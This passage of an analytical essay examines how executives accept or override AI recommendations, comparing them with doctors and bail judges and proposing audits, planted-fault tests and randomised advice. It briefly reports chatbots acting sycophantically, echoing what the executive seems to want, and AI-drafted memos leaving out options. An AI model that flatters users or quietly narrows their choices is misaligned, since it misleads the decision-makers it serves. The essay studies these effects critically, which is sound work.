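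| Feature | Doctors with drug alerts | Bail judges | Executives approving proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default response | Click past the alert | Decide as usual | Approve |
| Share of good recommendations | Low for many alerts | Depends on the policy behind them | Unknown, but colleagues have usually filtered them |
| When outcomes appear | Seldom traced to the alert | Within months, for released defendants | Often after years, for approved proposals |
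| Personal cost of dissent | Almost none | A short reason and some risk of blame | Low for a chief executive, higher for others |
| Volume | From about one a day to thousands a year | Many short hearings | A few large decisions and many small ones |

Approving is the default only when someone sends the executive a proposal. If she is already planning an acquisition and asks a chatbot about it, the easiest response to unwelcome advice is to close the chat and go ahead. An executive could therefore approve nearly every proposal from her staff and still disregard most of the advice she asks a chatbot for.

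Executives should also approve most recommendations because most are likely to be sound, and even a perfect reader would approve those. Kentucky's recommendations reflected the legislature's goals, but a company's software usually reflects goals its executives chose, and the staff who use it know what their boss tends to reject. Overrides should be more common when the software comes from outside and reflects someone else's priorities, as when a head office imposes it on its subsidiaries.

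Slow outcomes make a bad habit harder to correct, though they don't make either prediction more likely. By the time an acquisition has clearly failed, the company may have changed its strategy and the economy may have slowed, so the recommendation is only one possible cause of the failure. A rejected proposal usually has no result to examine. An executive could therefore trust the software too much or too little for years, and we should expect large differences between executives, as in the technology investment study.

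The best argument that executives will often override AI is that disagreeing carries little personal risk at the top of a company. A chief executive does not risk dismissal for rejecting a memo, whereas naviHealth's case managers did for missing a target. A division head who rejects a plan from the chief executive's favourite AI system is in a weaker position. Even at the top, refusal takes effort, because somebody has to explain it and find an alternative. In the experiment with Alex-3, 98 per cent of a comparison group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45 per cent did so when it was costly.

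The blame model may also apply if the company keeps the AI's recommendations on file, because an executive who rejected one and then lost money might have to explain the decision to the board, or even to a court.

Two hundred proposals a year is about four a week, which is hardly an overload. But AI makes proposals much easier to write, so their number may grow faster than the time available to read them. When developers at one software company used AI to produce more code, colleagues reviewed a smaller share of it.

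These features make near-universal approval the better prediction for proposals that others prepare, and an approval rate above 90 per cent would be unsurprising. Overriding is the better prediction for the smaller set of decisions that the executive has started herself, holds strong views about and has more information about than the software does. These may well be the most important decisions in the company.

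### Where the comparison with doctors and judges fails

A Dane County judge could disagree with the risk score but not change it, whereas an executive can influence a chatbot's recommendation through what she tells it. If she says that she plans to close a loss-making office and asks for advice, the chatbot may recommend closing it because she seems to want to. Her acceptance would be recorded even though she would have closed the office anyway. Bhidé says that chatbots "play courtier, not devil's advocate". *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that an AI model's value to managers depends on its ability to question their flawed premises.

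This makes some agreement rates harder to interpret for executives than for judges. If a judge agrees with a fixed score more often after seeing it, the judge's decisions must have changed, whereas a rise in agreement between an executive and a chatbot may mean that the chatbot changed its advice. The problem is smaller when the recommendation comes from staff who wrote their own prompts, although they may have told the software what the executive prefers.

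Doctors and judges also decide similar cases repeatedly, and researchers can at least agree on what counts as a bad result, such as a bleed or a missed court date. An executive might consider a factory closure, a change of supplier and a new chief engineer in the same week. Two competent reviewers might disagree about whether any of these was a mistake, because one cares more about this year's profit and the other about keeping skilled staff. That makes it hard to say which of the executive's overrides were appropriate.

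Finally, the hospital or court usually decides which cases the tool covers. A senior executive can often decide when to ask for AI advice, and may ask only when she is unsure or only when she wants support for a decision. Her acceptance rate could be high in the first situation and even higher in the second, for different reasons.

### Two executives with the same rejection rate

Suppose an executive receives 200 proposals a year. When she reads carefully, she spots 60 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. She approves everything else, including whatever she has not read. If she reads a share *r* of proposals carefully and a share *b* of them are bad, her rejection rate is:

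*r* × (0.60 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*))

In the first case, 10 per cent of the proposals are bad (20 of 200) and she reads half of them carefully, 10 bad and 90 good. She rejects 6 of the bad ones and, on average, 4.5 of the good ones. That is 10.5 rejections, or 5.25 per cent of the 200 proposals. She approves the other 14 bad proposals.

In the second case, she reads everything, but only about 0.45 per cent of the proposals are bad, which is slightly fewer than one a year. She again rejects 10.5 proposals a year on average, nearly all of them good, and approves a bad one about once every three years.

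| Share read carefully | Bad proposals received | Rejection rate | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 5.25% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 5.25% | 14 |
| 25% | 58 | 5.25% | 49 |

In the last row, she reads only a quarter of the proposals but has the same rejection rate, because 29 per cent of the proposals are bad. A board that saw only the rejection rate could not work out both how much she reads and how good the proposals are, so it could not tell a well-run company from one that approves a bad proposal almost every week.

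The rate also varies by chance. With an average of 10.5 rejections a year, there could easily be 5 in one year and 16 in the next, so a board should not read much into a moderate change.

More proposals can do harm even if the executive herself doesn't change. Suppose she has time to read 100 proposals a year and approves the rest unread, 10 per cent of all proposals are bad, and AI helps her staff write 600 instead of 200. She still rejects 10.5 a year, so her rejection rate falls from 5.25 to 1.75 per cent, while the number of bad proposals she approves rises from 14 to 54. Someone who looked only at the rate might think the proposals had got better.

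### When the software chooses the options

In the examples so far, the executive sees the proposal she ought to reject. But when AI software drafts a list of options, she does not see the ones it leaves out. After an update stopped US immigration software from recommending release, there were half as many releases, while officers accepted its detention recommendations almost as often as before.

Suppose an executive makes 100 decisions a year from software-generated memos that list several options and recommend one. She takes the recommended option 85 times and chooses "wait six months" the other 15 times. A new version of the software stops listing the option to wait. She thinks of it herself in 5 of the 15 cases and takes the recommended option in the other 10. Her acceptance rate rises from 85 to 95 per cent because the software left out an option, but on a dashboard the rise would look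 like growing trust in the software.

An executive has more power to resist this than an immigration officer does, because she can send the memo back and ask for other options. She is likely to send it back when she knows the subject well, but she is least likely to notice a gap on unfamiliar subjects, where she most needs the advice.

Some evidence suggests that language models and executives look at problems differently. Powerful Problem Solving's *Don't let your LLM drive* describes a test in which 13 leading models each took a questionnaire 200 times. The questionnaire measures which kinds of question a person tends to ask when making a decision, and the models' mix differed markedly from that of 1,600 executives who had taken courses at the business school IMD. A self-assessment does not show which options a model would leave out of a real memo, but if every division of a company used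 the same model, any gap would appear in all of their memos.

### Measurements that would tell more

The two executives who both reject 5.25 per cent of proposals look different on other measures.

| Measure | Reads half, 10% bad | Reads all, 0.45% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| Rejections that were right | 57% | 5% |
| Approved proposals that were bad | 7.4% | 0.2% |
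| Planted faults caught | 30% | 60% |

The second row is misleading. The executive who skips half her reading has the better record of justified rejections because she receives so many bad proposals, while the careful reader seems to reject good ideas for no reason. A company that reviewed only the rejections would criticise the careful reader instead of the one who skips her reading.

Checking a random sample of approved proposals works better, provided the checkers have more time or information than the executive had. If they could identify every bad proposal, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 in the first case and about a 6 per cent chance in the second. If they made mistakes as often as she does, they would flag on average about 2.7 of the 30 proposals in the first case and 1.5 in the second, a difference too small to rely on.

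Someone can directly measure how carefully an executive reads proposals by inserting a known error into a few of them, as the researchers did with the documents attributed to Alex-3, and counting how many she catches. The result does not depend on how many bad proposals her staff normally send. She should agree to the test in advance, and someone has to withdraw the faulty proposals before anyone acts on them.

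None of these measures shows whether the AI changed the executive's mind. The easiest way to find out is to have her write down her own decision before she opens the recommendation, as the Nigerian health workers did with their care plans. But people may be more reluctant to change course once they have written down a decision.

A company could also remove the recommendation, but not the facts, from a random half of the proposals. If she approved 90 of the 100 proposals with a recommendation and 80 of the 100 without one, the recommendation's estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. One executive's yearly total is barely enough to detect an effect of that size, so the company would have to pool results from several executives. Withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention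 on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tests this by withholding advice on two randomly chosen tasks, then measuring how often participants accept it on later ones.

For decisions about amounts, a company can randomise the advice itself. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then received either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation and could revise the allocation. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect.

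Choi and colleagues also found that 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios and 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice. A log that counted any such move as acceptance would show an acceptance rate of 77 per cent, about twice the advice's actual influence, because people typically moved only about halfway to it.

Executives could take part in a similar test when two options are both defensible. If marketing budgets of £4 million and £6 million both seem reasonable, the software could recommend one at random. If the executives who saw the higher figure then budgeted £740,000 more on average, the advice would have had the same influence as in the pension experiment.

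A company could check what the AI's memos leave out by asking someone who has not seen them to list the options for a random sample of decisions. The executive would then choose from both lists combined. The share of decisions in which she picked an option missing from the memo would estimate how often the omissions matter, which her acceptance rate does not measure.
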